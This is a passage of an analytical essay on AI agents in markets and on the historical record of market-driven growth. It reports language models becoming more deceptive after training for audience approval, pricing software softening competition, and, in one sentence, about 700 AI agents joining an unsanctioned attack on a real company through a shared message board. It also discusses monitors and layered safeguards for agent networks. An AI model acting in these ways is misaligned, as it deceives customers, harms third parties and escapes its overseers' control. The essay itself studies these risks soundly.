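Problems increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most started from a low level. The share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, which is a relative increase of 57 per cent but only about five more in every thousand pitches. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing fewer unsupported numbers.

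El and Zou call those numbers disinformation. Their check flagged any figure that wasn't in the source, so it would catch an invented death toll, but it would also flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere and miss a lie that contained no number. Populist language isn't necessarily false either.

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing gains and harms from different training runs. Its 6.3 per cent gain in sales and 14 per cent rise in deception come from two separate runs of Llama, and deception rose by only 5.7 per cent in the run that gained 6.3 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 per cent with harms from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 per cent. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain and a 189 per cent rise in disinformation, come from a single run. The mismatch doesn't overturn the finding, because harms also rose in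 the runs that gained 6.3 and 4.9 per cent. The gains are the percentage points above 50 that the trained version scored when the audience chose between it and the untrained version, so they don't measure sales or votes directly.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and location. Misleading pitches and populist language still rose in every case, but the other problems often fell, and only 13 of the 20 comparisons showed an increase. The trained models gained more on average with this audience, so greater competitive success did not always increase every type of harm.

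Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent) in a test with Llama. The significance test treats these choices as independent, although 38 people made about 25 each. More importantly, participants never saw whether a product lived up to its description. Real customers can return goods and leave bad reviews, and El and Zou acknowledge that such feedback might reduce the problem.

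Most of the models' improvement probably came from better writing, with some dishonesty as a side effect. In the Llama run that people tested, misleading pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points, while the trained model's share of wins was 5.9 points above half. Even if every additional misleading pitch won a comparison that an honest one would have lost, that would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. In the Qwen run where deception rose by 57 per cent, the gain was only 0.08 points. However, the checks may have missed subtler exaggeration.

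The argument that competition selects against honesty depends on dishonesty winning customers. If dishonesty is mostly a side effect, developers could remove the misleading texts from the training data and keep nearly all the gain. El and Zou didn't test this. They also didn't train a model on randomly chosen texts, which would have shown how much of the rise came from additional training of any kind. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's service blocked the training, though it allowed the sales and social media tasks.

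### Failures that need different remedies

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino expected AI agents to make markets more efficient than human traders do. They may yet be right, since some of the agents came close to efficiency, but the experiments cast doubt on the assumption that rules that work for people will also work for software. Agents traded too little in Struski and colleagues' auctions, while prices were high in Keppo and colleagues' markets and ruinously low in *Agent Bazaar*.

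A remedy for one failure can cause another. Telling every firm to hold its price may prevent bankruptcies, but a cartel would give its members the same instruction. Adding competitors brought prices close to the competitive level in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, where sellers couldn't go bankrupt. But in two of the three markets that Karten and colleagues compared, five competitors were enough to ruin most firms. A regulator would have to know which failure a market was heading for, and that might change when firms updated their software.

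How far the results apply to real markets depends on the experiment. The main weakness of El and Zou's study is its simulated audiences, because a model playing a customer may not react to a sales pitch as a real customer would. The study also used very small models, and training may affect much larger ones differently. These objections matter less for the pricing and auction experiments, which studied the agents' own behaviour and included some of the most capable models available at the time. But in most of those markets every trader ran on the same model, whereas real markets mix different models with people, and Keppo and colleagues found that mixing can change the result considerably.

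Results also depend on the model. In the same simulated market, most firms failed with Gemini 3 Flash and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is risky to generalise about AI agents from one model. Models change quickly too, and a later version could fix a failure or introduce a new one. Students also vary, but economists have repeated Smith's kind of auction with people for more than sixty years.

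The firms that deploy agents will also choose their instructions, and Erlei and Meub's experiment provides some evidence on whether honest instructions are profitable. Sellers told to maximise the total gain treated customers well but lost money when customers couldn't check which treatment they had received. Competition would presumably drive such sellers out. When customers could check, sellers told to care about fairness earned more on average than sellers told to care only about themselves. But each market contained only one type of seller, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fair seller would survive among selfish ones.

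## Automated markets and AI agent societies in operation

Some markets already run largely on software, which places orders on stock exchanges and sets prices at petrol stations. These markets are harder to study than laboratory markets, but any losses in them fall on real customers.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, issued preliminary findings twelve days later and final ones on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

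1. News of the Greek debt crisis had made traders nervous all day. By mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers, as the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010).
2. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. They were worth over $4 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", in the words of the final report, which Mother Jones (2010) quoted.
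3. High-frequency traders, whose programs usually hold a position only briefly, bought many of these contracts and soon began selling them again, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.
5. Other traders make money from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Share indices that were already down over 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes.
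6. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices rose almost as quickly as they had fallen.

Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded on the day of the Flash Crash fell by 5, 10 or even 15 per cent before recovering, according to the official summary reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

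The selling program did so much damage because its rule used trading volume as a guide to how many buyers there were. Suppose 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 80,000, the program sells 7,200, although no new buyer has appeared. The investor only wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the investor could have sold the contracts as a block or managed the sale itself. A person managing the sale would probably have slowed down once prices started to collapse.

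How much blame the seller deserves is still unclear. Most press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The regulators didn't name it, and the firm said perhaps 250 others had traded the same contract that day (CNNMoney, 2010). Chilton thought there was no single culprit. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash.

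These programs were useful, or at least harmless, on ordinary days, and none of their owners wanted a crash. The episode is therefore good evidence that programs can each do what their owners ask and still fail as a system. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the losses fell mainly on people who happened to sell during those minutes. An accelerationist could point out that the market corrected itself before any official understood what was happening. But somebody had written the rule that imposed the pause, and we can't tell from a single event how far prices would have fallen without it.

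### What the race for speed costs

Automation also costs people a small amount every day. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.01. The firm hurries to withdraw the offer while others hurry to accept it, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Firms that post offers sometimes lose these races, so they protect themselves by charging everyone slightly more, including pension funds that don't take part in the races.

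Ordinary market data record only the winners of races between high-frequency traders. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) therefore used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including those that arrived too late. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes the data as 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. For the hundred largest companies, there was about one race per minute in each company's shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20 per cent of all trading volume.

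The average race was worth only half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change), but together the races cost about 0.5 basis points of everything traded, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. Exchanges that eliminated them would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what people pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* puts the total at about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets and says that six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of race wins and losses. The global figure is extrapolated from one exchange in one season, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

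Automation has also made trading cheaper. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its quotes automatically, starting with some shares before others, which made algorithmic trading easier. In a 2011 study of the change, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that where algorithmic trading increased, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, at least for large companies. The market was calm at the time, so the study provides little evidence about days like 6 May.

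The two findings are compatible because computers can lower the cost of trading even if a particular rule, here that the earliest message wins, wastes part of the gain. An exchange could instead collect orders for a tenth of a second and match them all at one price. A lead of five millionths of a second would then matter only if news arrived in the last five millionths of a second before the auction, or about one time in 20,000. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a market's rules determine what trading software learns to do. If an exchange rewards speed, more competition makes firms faster but does not necessarily improve prices.

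### Petrol prices after the software arrived

German petrol stations could easily buy pricing software from 2017 onward. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. They had price records but no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became common.

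Comparing users with non-users could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when it expects better business anyway. The researchers dealt with this by using decisions at each brand's headquarters, because a brand's national adoption makes its station in a small town more likely to get the software, whatever is happening in that town.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors reported these results:

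| Local market | Effect of the software on margins |
|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor | No increase |
| Station with competitors | Up 9% |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | Up 28% |

A revised version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), reports the same pattern. Margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in two-station towns only when both stations had the software. This pattern is more informative than the exact percentages, because if the software simply helped owners understand their customers, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, concluded that adoption "may have softened competition".

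Pricing programs had already learned to keep prices high without communicating in the laboratory, and the German data suggest the same can happen with real customers. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer who had adopted the software, and a brand that bought it may have changed its strategy in other ways at the same time. They knew of no direct evidence that any petrol company or software firm had behaved anticompetitively.

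The cost to each driver is modest. If a station used to keep 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise in that margin would add about €1.12 to a 50-litre tank. But drivers pay station owners more without getting better fuel, and have no obvious way to notice. The software probably did what its owners wanted, so making it follow their instructions more closely wouldn't help.

### Agents that bargain for people

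More capable agents have begun to bargain on behalf of individuals. Chen and colleagues describe two recent trials. In one, Project Swap, agents traded books for 201 people. Participants scored 0.55 on a scale based on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise representation of what people wanted, rather than poor trading, caused 85 per cent of the shortfall. Perrier's theoretical worry about an agent that has learned its owner's tastes imperfectly therefore seems to apply in practice.

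In Project Deal, the same bicycle sold for $38 when the seller's agent was Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and for $65 when it was Opus, a larger one. One bicycle is weak evidence of an average price gap. The fairness ratings are more worrying, because participants rated the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale. A customer who can't tell that her agent got a poor price has no reason to switch agents, so competition may not correct the problem.

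### General intelligence as a patchwork

Most trading programs carry out a strategy that somebody wrote. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that an exchange full of such programs is a society of firms, not of agents. Language-model agents, by contrast, can choose their own steps, ask one another for help and divide up a job. Some researchers expect large groups of them to become more intelligent than any single model.

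In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They think it might first appear as a network of narrower agents with different skills and tools, which they call the patchwork hypothesis. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth assigns the work and assembles the result. Developers usually imagine AGI instead as one model that they could test before release.

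The main argument for expecting many specialized AI agents is based on cost. A business won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough, so demand should produce many specialists and software that directs each job to the right one. Shared standards for communication between agents make this easier. The network will grow slowly if connecting agents stays expensive, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

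AGI could arrive without any single laboratory knowing. People might be part of the system, doing physical or specialised jobs while the agents set the goals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems across many fields that none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

The hypothesis depends on specialists remaining useful as general models improve. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's agent groups is often superficial, because the "specialists" are frequently one general model with different instructions. The groups gain mostly from many copies working at the same time. Ten copies can search ten archives in the time one copy takes to search one, but the extra copies don't help if the archives are in a language the model can't read. Genewein and colleagues consider it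 an open question whether copies of the same model can achieve more together than this gain in speed.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always been social. They describe language, writing and bureaucracy as earlier "intelligence explosions" that joined people into larger thinking groups. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the wider economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people and even more AI agents working together in changing combinations.

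Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from single models. Some models' written reasoning on hard problems resembles a debate in which different voices question and correct each other. They report that encouraging this debate improved accuracy, and that models developed the habit when training rewarded only correct answers. This is fairly good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weak evidence that separate agents will argue usefully, because the voices in one model share the same problem, text and reward, and separate agents may share none of these.

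### The safeguards each side proposes

Both papers conclude that making each agent safe won't be enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Automatic pauses, identities tied to a legal owner, deposits that a harmful agent forfeits |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop it |
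| Monitoring | Trained human overseers, searches for clusters of agents with unusual abilities |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power |

Several of these ideas come from older markets. The pauses resemble the one that stopped E-Mini trading, though they would also respond to signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents. A small tax on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding one another with offers. Agents could also pay for the harm they cause others, as factories would under a pollution tax. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text 95 per cent identical to existing entries would pay a high fee, because the added text would make the database slower and less accurate for everyone else.

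The proposal also includes a barrier between the agents' market and the outside world, with people approving important actions. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents are valuable because they can affect the world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let them cause harm. Agents may act too quickly and too often for people to check what they do. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

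Evans and colleagues offer general principles instead of a list like that of Tomašev and colleagues. They compare training a model on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and say this can't work for billions of agents. They prefer what they call institutional alignment, in which agents could have defined roles like those in a courtroom. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles. AI systems would also check one another. A labour ministry's system might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's system might examine the government's AI systems. Evans and colleagues doubt that human officials with spreadsheets could detect collusion among advanced trading systems.

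Both plans need the checks to fail independently. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. If every layer relies on the same model with the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Chen and colleagues recommend treating agreement among copies of one agent as a single source, and the same caution should apply to auditors. Courts and ministries would have to use different models, but only a few companies make the most capable ones.

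The petrol study points to another gap. Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to look for signs of price-fixing in the network of transactions, but two petrol stations can each post a high price without ever dealing with each other. To detect this, a monitor would need to know what competitive prices would have been, and the economists needed a natural experiment and several years to work that out.

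### Two million agents and very few replies

Evans and colleagues call Moltbook one of two "embryonic glimpses" of the future they expect. Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, where people can post only through their agents. By April it had over two million agents, which made it a natural place to look for collective intelligence.

Li and colleagues placed their own agents on the site, disguised as ordinary members. These agents posted tasks and then stayed out of the discussion. The tasks formed three tiers, each meant to test something the tier above it required.

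| Tier | Task | Posts | Posts with an outside reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Combining information | School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments were right |
| Basic interaction | Adding the next number to a count | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments were right |

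The society scored 0.14 per cent on the exam questions, compared with 15.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.0 per cent for GPT-5.2, each working alone. Most of the gap arose because 98.4 per cent of the questions received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the society's discussions reached three right answers, compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

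Li and colleagues also tested whether the discussions were useful to other models. They removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three did better, five did worse and one didn't change. The differences are too small to mean much. GPT-5.2, for example, answered two more questions correctly after reading the discussions, but its score without them also varied by two questions between runs. A model that graded the comments judged 76.5 per cent of them superficial or irrelevant.

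In the arithmetic tier, a post might ask how many points a basketball player scored in four years, while separate comments gave her games per year and her points per game. Eleven of the twelve comments that attempted such a problem were correct, so the agents could combine information from others, but they rarely tried. They did worse at counting, which was meant to be easier, so the tiers don't follow the intended order of difficulty. Ten of the 17 replies to the counting posts were spam or off topic.

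The disguised agents may have received less attention than others. In Moltbook's first days, agents wrote about two and a half comments for every post, far more than the exam questions attracted. The site may have become less active since then, or its members may have ignored exam questions from unfamiliar accounts. But Li and colleagues also examined ordinary posts and found that discussions seldom went beyond one round of replies, even when a post was popular.

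The result is strong evidence against the idea that a large enough crowd of capable agents will start to think together. It is much weaker evidence about the patchwork hypothesis, because Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents with a reason to take on work and a system that directs each job to a suitable specialist. Agents on Moltbook gained nothing by answering correctly, and no mechanism directed questions to agents likely to answer them.

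### Talking about institutions and having them

An earlier study, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), seems to describe a much livelier place. It covers nine days of activity up to 5 February, including 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It reports that the agents developed governance, an economy and organised religion within five days. One group founded "Crustafarianism", which had five tenets, a lobster god and 51 subscribers.

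Zhang and colleagues identified most of these developments by searching for keywords. They counted 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of economic matters. Keyword counts can't distinguish agents that obey rules from agents that write about them, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about governments and religions. An institution should change what its members do. For instance, people behave differently because they know a court can make them pay damages.

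By that standard, Moltbook had few institutions, if any. Nearly half of its communities went inactive within an hour of their creation. Among pairs of agents where one had replied to the other, only 4.1 per cent had replies in both directions, and no conversation went deeper than four levels. Of the responses to posts meant to manipulate agents, 17 per cent treated the manipulation as interesting philosophy and 7.5 per cent were warnings or reports. The warnings and reports are perhaps the beginning of a norm.

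The number of independent agents is also unclear. About one in seven agents showed signs of coordination with others, such as matching names or duplicate posts, which suggests they shared an owner. The largest such operation posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names. Activity rose and fell with working hours in Europe and North America, so people were probably directing much of it.

Using the same keyword method, the study classified 13,644 posts as pro-human and 646 as anti-human, a ratio of about 21 to 1 and its most reassuring figure. Nearly 90 per cent of posts were neither. The ratio makes it unlikely that hostility to people was common on the site, but developers train models to use friendly language, and that language doesn't show what the agents would do if their interests conflicted with someone else's.

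The most popular post, "NUCLEAR WAR", supposedly received 730,718 upvotes. That is about 27 for every agent in the data, and another post described a flaw that let agents vote many times. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents liked. This also weakens the study's claim that posts attacking or manipulating other agents received six times the engagement of normal ones. Zhang and colleagues counted 15,915 such attacks, and the posts among them had an average score of 309. The four highest-scoring posts account for at least 174 points of that average.

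### What makes agents coordinate

Lee and colleagues argue that no true society of AI agents exists yet. In their view, it would need agents with their own objectives, the freedom to pursue them, enforced rules, and a large population whose members interact repeatedly. A chatbot that serves a billion people doesn't qualify, because its copies never influence each other. Moltbook had a large population, but its agents had very little continued contact with one another.

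In July 2026, by contrast, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test joined an unsanctioned attack on a real company and coordinated through a shared message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That group was less than a thousandth the size of Moltbook's agent population.

No experiment has isolated the cause, and the two groups may have differed in ability as well as circumstances. The most likely explanation is that agents coordinate when they share a task and a channel through which one agent's work reaches the others. Smith's student traders had both, since each wanted a profit and could hear every offer. The German petrol stations may have needed no channel beyond the prices on their signs. The number of agents in a network is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and overseers would learn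 more from what the agents are trying to do and whether they can see one another's work. Closing every channel would also prevent the useful cooperation that the patchwork hypothesis predicts, because agents can divide up a calculation on the same message board they could use to divide up an attack.

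## The historical record of market-driven growth

AI agents have been trading for only a few years, but market economies have been growing for more than two centuries, long enough to show effects on how long people live and what they can afford. This record of growth is the best evidence accelerationists have that people benefit, and it is the basis for Andreessen's claim that free markets lift people out of poverty.

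### Longer and richer lives

Average world income per person, adjusted for inflation, has risen about fourteenfold since 1820, according to the Maddison Project, which compiles historical estimates of national income. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, and more than doubled in every region, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. The historian James Riley estimated the world average at about 29 in 1820, so nearly all of the gain since 1820 came after 1900.

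Poverty is harder to measure. Moatsos's *Global extreme poverty* estimates the cost of the cheapest diet that meets basic needs in each country and year, and adds an allowance for housing, clothing and heating. By this measure, 76 per cent of people were extremely poor in 1820 and 10 per cent in 2018. The share fell below half only in the mid-1950s, then halved by 2001 and again by 2014.

The number of extremely poor people hardly changed, at 757 million in 1820 and 764 million in 2018. But the world's population grew from about 1 billion to more than 7.5 billion, so the number who were not extremely poor rose from about 240 million to nearly 7 billion. There was therefore no progress over two centuries in the number of extremely poor people, but a newborn child's chance of being one of them fell from about three in four to about one in ten.

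The World Bank instead uses one poverty line for every country, now $3 a day. Raising the line from $2.15 in June 2025 added 125 million people to the count, although nobody had become poorer, as Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains. By the new line, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty* credits most of the fall to economic growth in East and South Asia.

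Progress has since stalled. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that the poverty rate has not changed since 2019. Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) calculates that the rate would rise from about 10 to 15 per cent by 2050 if countries stayed on their current paths, partly because populations are growing fastest in the poorest countries.

The early poverty figures are much less reliable than the recent ones. Moatsos gives his 1820 estimates the lowest quality rating for every region, and his direct price records begin only in 1924. The large fall in poverty since 1950 seems secure, but researchers still dispute how poor people were in 1820.

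### Who keeps the value of an invention

Andreessen argues that the gains from this growth did not go mainly to the people who own new technology. "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (Nordhaus, 2004), which he cites, estimates that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value their innovations create. Andreessen infers that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one.

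Nordhaus used data on profits and productivity in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it keeps part of the saving as extra profit until rivals catch up, and the rest reaches other people, mostly through lower prices. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the saving at first, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year. The saving itself continues, so the innovator's share of the total ends up well below 7 per cent. A simplified version of the calculation is

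$$\frac{\text{innovator's gain}}{\text{total gain}} = \frac{a/(r+\lambda)}{1/r} = \frac{a\,r}{r+\lambda}$$

Here $a$ is the share the innovator keeps at first, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the extra profit shrinks, and $r$ is the discount rate on future gains. If $a$ is 7 per cent, $\lambda$ is 20 per cent and $r$ is 9 per cent, the innovator keeps about 2.2 per cent.

The estimate is good evidence that innovators don't capture most of what they create. It doesn't show that everybody gains, since lower prices do little for a person with no income. The total includes gains from publicly funded research, which private innovators didn't create alone, and it leaves out harm that has no price. The low figure also depends on rivals catching up. If a firm's AI systems kept it permanently ahead, $\lambda$ would be zero and the firm would keep the full 7 per cent, or more if it could capture a larger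 share at the start.

### A market that coordinated an atrocity

Between the sixteenth century and the 1860s, ships left Africa for the Americas with about 12.5 million enslaved people, and about 1.8 million of them died on the way, according to the SlaveVoyages database. Like Hayek's tin market, the trade coordinated many people's actions without requiring them to understand the whole, and a Londoner could sweeten her tea without knowing anything about it. When Europeans bought more sugar, planters could pay more for enslaved workers, and merchants in Liverpool or Nantes sent more ships. The merchants loaded Indian cloth and Birmingham metalwork to exchange for captives on the African coast. Credit let planters pay later, and insurance spread the cost of a lost ship.

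In 1781 the crew of the slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captives into the sea, claiming that water was running short. The owners then sought £30 from their insurers for each person killed. The courts treated the case as a dispute over cargo, and a jury found for the owners in 1783. Lord Mansfield's court allowed a new trial, but no record shows that one took place.

An accelerationist can rightly object that slavery is theft, not free exchange, and that states chartered slaving companies and enforced the ownership of people. But anyone who makes this objection concedes that a society must decide who can be owned before a market opens, and prices can't decide that. The first welfare theorem covers only gains and losses to the parties in an economy, so it leaves out the losses of captives, whom the law treated as goods.

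People ended the slave trade through politics and force. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791 and founded independent Haiti in 1804. British campaigners sent Parliament more than 500 petitions in 1792 alone. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most British colonies, granting the owners £20 million in compensation and the people they had enslaved nothing. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because it was becoming unprofitable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. The evidence seems to favour Drescher, and if he is right, the trade would have continued if left to the market.

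### Whether capitalism first made people poorer

Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, argue that the spread of capitalism lowered living standards in every region they studied. Following the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, they date capitalism from the long sixteenth century, so the period they cover includes conquest and colonial rule as well as industrialization.

They distrust historical figures for GDP because these can rise while people lose their livelihoods. If a landlord fences off a forest to sell timber, the sales count as output, but the firewood that villagers used to gather may never have counted. In India, GDP per person rose by 27 per cent from 1870 to 1921, while famines killed tens of millions and life expectancy fell by a fifth. Sullivan and Hickel therefore looked at men's heights, at deaths, and at whether an unskilled labourer could support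 a family, using the measure

$$\text{welfare ratio} = \frac{\text{pay for 250 days' work}}{\text{cost of a year's basic needs for four people}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the family could get by. The ratio was above 1 in most places and periods, so near-universal destitution probably wasn't normal before 1820. The exceptions came with famine, war and dispossession. In the 1520s, Mexicans under forced labour received 3 per cent of a basic basket. Western Europe had 16 years with famine in the fifteenth century and 61 in the seventeenth. Wages in its richest parts regained their fifteenth-century level only in the 1880s. Sullivan and Hickel credit the later improvement to labour movements, anti-colonial movements and public services.

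Their starting point matters a great deal because the Black Death had killed so many people that fifteenth-century workers were scarce and well paid. *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of England from 1250 to 1870, finds that plague-driven swings in population heavily influenced real wages. Pay would probably have fallen in the sixteenth century as the population recovered, even without capitalism. The historian John Hatcher also doubts that fifteenth-century labourers found 250 days of work a year. Joe Hasell and Max Roser replied in 2019 to an earlier version of Hickel's argument, pointing out that historical income estimates are meant to include food people grow for themselves.

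Whether poverty in China rose or fell between 1990 and 2005 depends on the poverty line used. On the World Bank's older line of $1.90 a day, it fell from 66 per cent to 19 per cent. By Moatsos's measure, it rose from 0.2 per cent to 24 per cent, with a peak of 68 per cent in 1995. Sullivan and Hickel think food became more expensive as China dismantled its socialist system of provision. Moatsos questions his own 1990 figure, because shops may not have had goods to sell at the official prices.

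Part of the disagreement is about what "capitalism" means. If it includes conquest and forced labour, its early record is terrible, but someone who means voluntary exchange will blame empires for the same deaths. Sullivan and Hickel show when conditions got worse and better more convincingly than they show why, and they acknowledge that the causes of the improvement need more research. But they weaken the popular story that markets rescued humanity from starvation. They cite the economic historian Robert Allen's estimates that extreme poverty affected only 5 to 10 per cent of people in England in 1688 and, on evidence from a single region, about 23 per cent in India in 1810. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a world rate of 76 per cent in 1820.

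### Sixty years of slow wages

Britain industrialised first, so it has the longest record of how workers fared. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compared what workers produced with what their pay could buy.

| Britain | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | up 46% | up 12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | up 90% | up 123% |

Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen thinks new technology raised the demand for capital, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent and profits took a larger share of national income. Owners saved and invested much of their profits. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

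In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) repeated the comparison with newer data and found a smaller gap. Output per worker rose by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and real wages rose by 18 per cent on Allen's own price index. Labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, while capital gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

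Workers could keep their share and still fall behind because they didn't buy what they made. Suppose a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth falls by 20 per cent. Her employer now pays her the equivalent of 25 per cent more cloth, but she can't buy any more bread.

*When Did Growth Begin?* argues that population growth may also explain much of the pause in wage growth. Crafts estimates that before the industrial revolution, population growth as fast as Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was an achievement. Other researchers' wage series show gains of 35 and 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

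By most of these estimates, pay lagged behind output for about sixty years, which is longer than most working lives, so many early industrial workers never benefited from the later rise in wages. The recovery in Allen's account also depended on new capital eventually making workers more valuable, which machines that replaced workers completely would not do.

### Deaths and damage without a price

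The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* report for 2024 attributed 8.1 million deaths in 2021 to air pollution. Outdoor particles, from sources such as traffic, power stations and farming, accounted for about 4.7 million. Smoke from cooking at home with wood, dung or charcoal accounted for another 3.1 million. These are statistical estimates of early deaths, because death certificates rarely list air pollution as the cause. Economic growth pays for electric stoves, which reduce smoke in homes, but it may also pay for coal plants that power the stoves and pollute the air outside.

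Estimates of climate damage vary much more. Economists usually express this damage as the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Lint Barrage and Nordhaus put it at about $66 in 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency at about $190 in 2023, and Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig at over $1,000 in 2024. People now emit about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so one year's emissions would do damage worth roughly 2, 6 or 33 per cent of annual world output, depending on which estimate is right. Much of the disagreement is about how far heat slows whole economies and how much weight to give people in the future.

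Research on the economic effects of climate change is still unsettled. In 2024 researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected that climate change would lower average world income by 19 per cent by mid-century. They withdrew the paper in December 2025 after critics found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had distorted the result.

Growth also protects people from climate hazards. The World Bank reports that the share of people at high risk from these hazards fell from one in three in 2010 to one in six in 2024, as more people gained social protection and basic infrastructure. It also estimates that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5 per cent to global emissions.

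### What made lives longer

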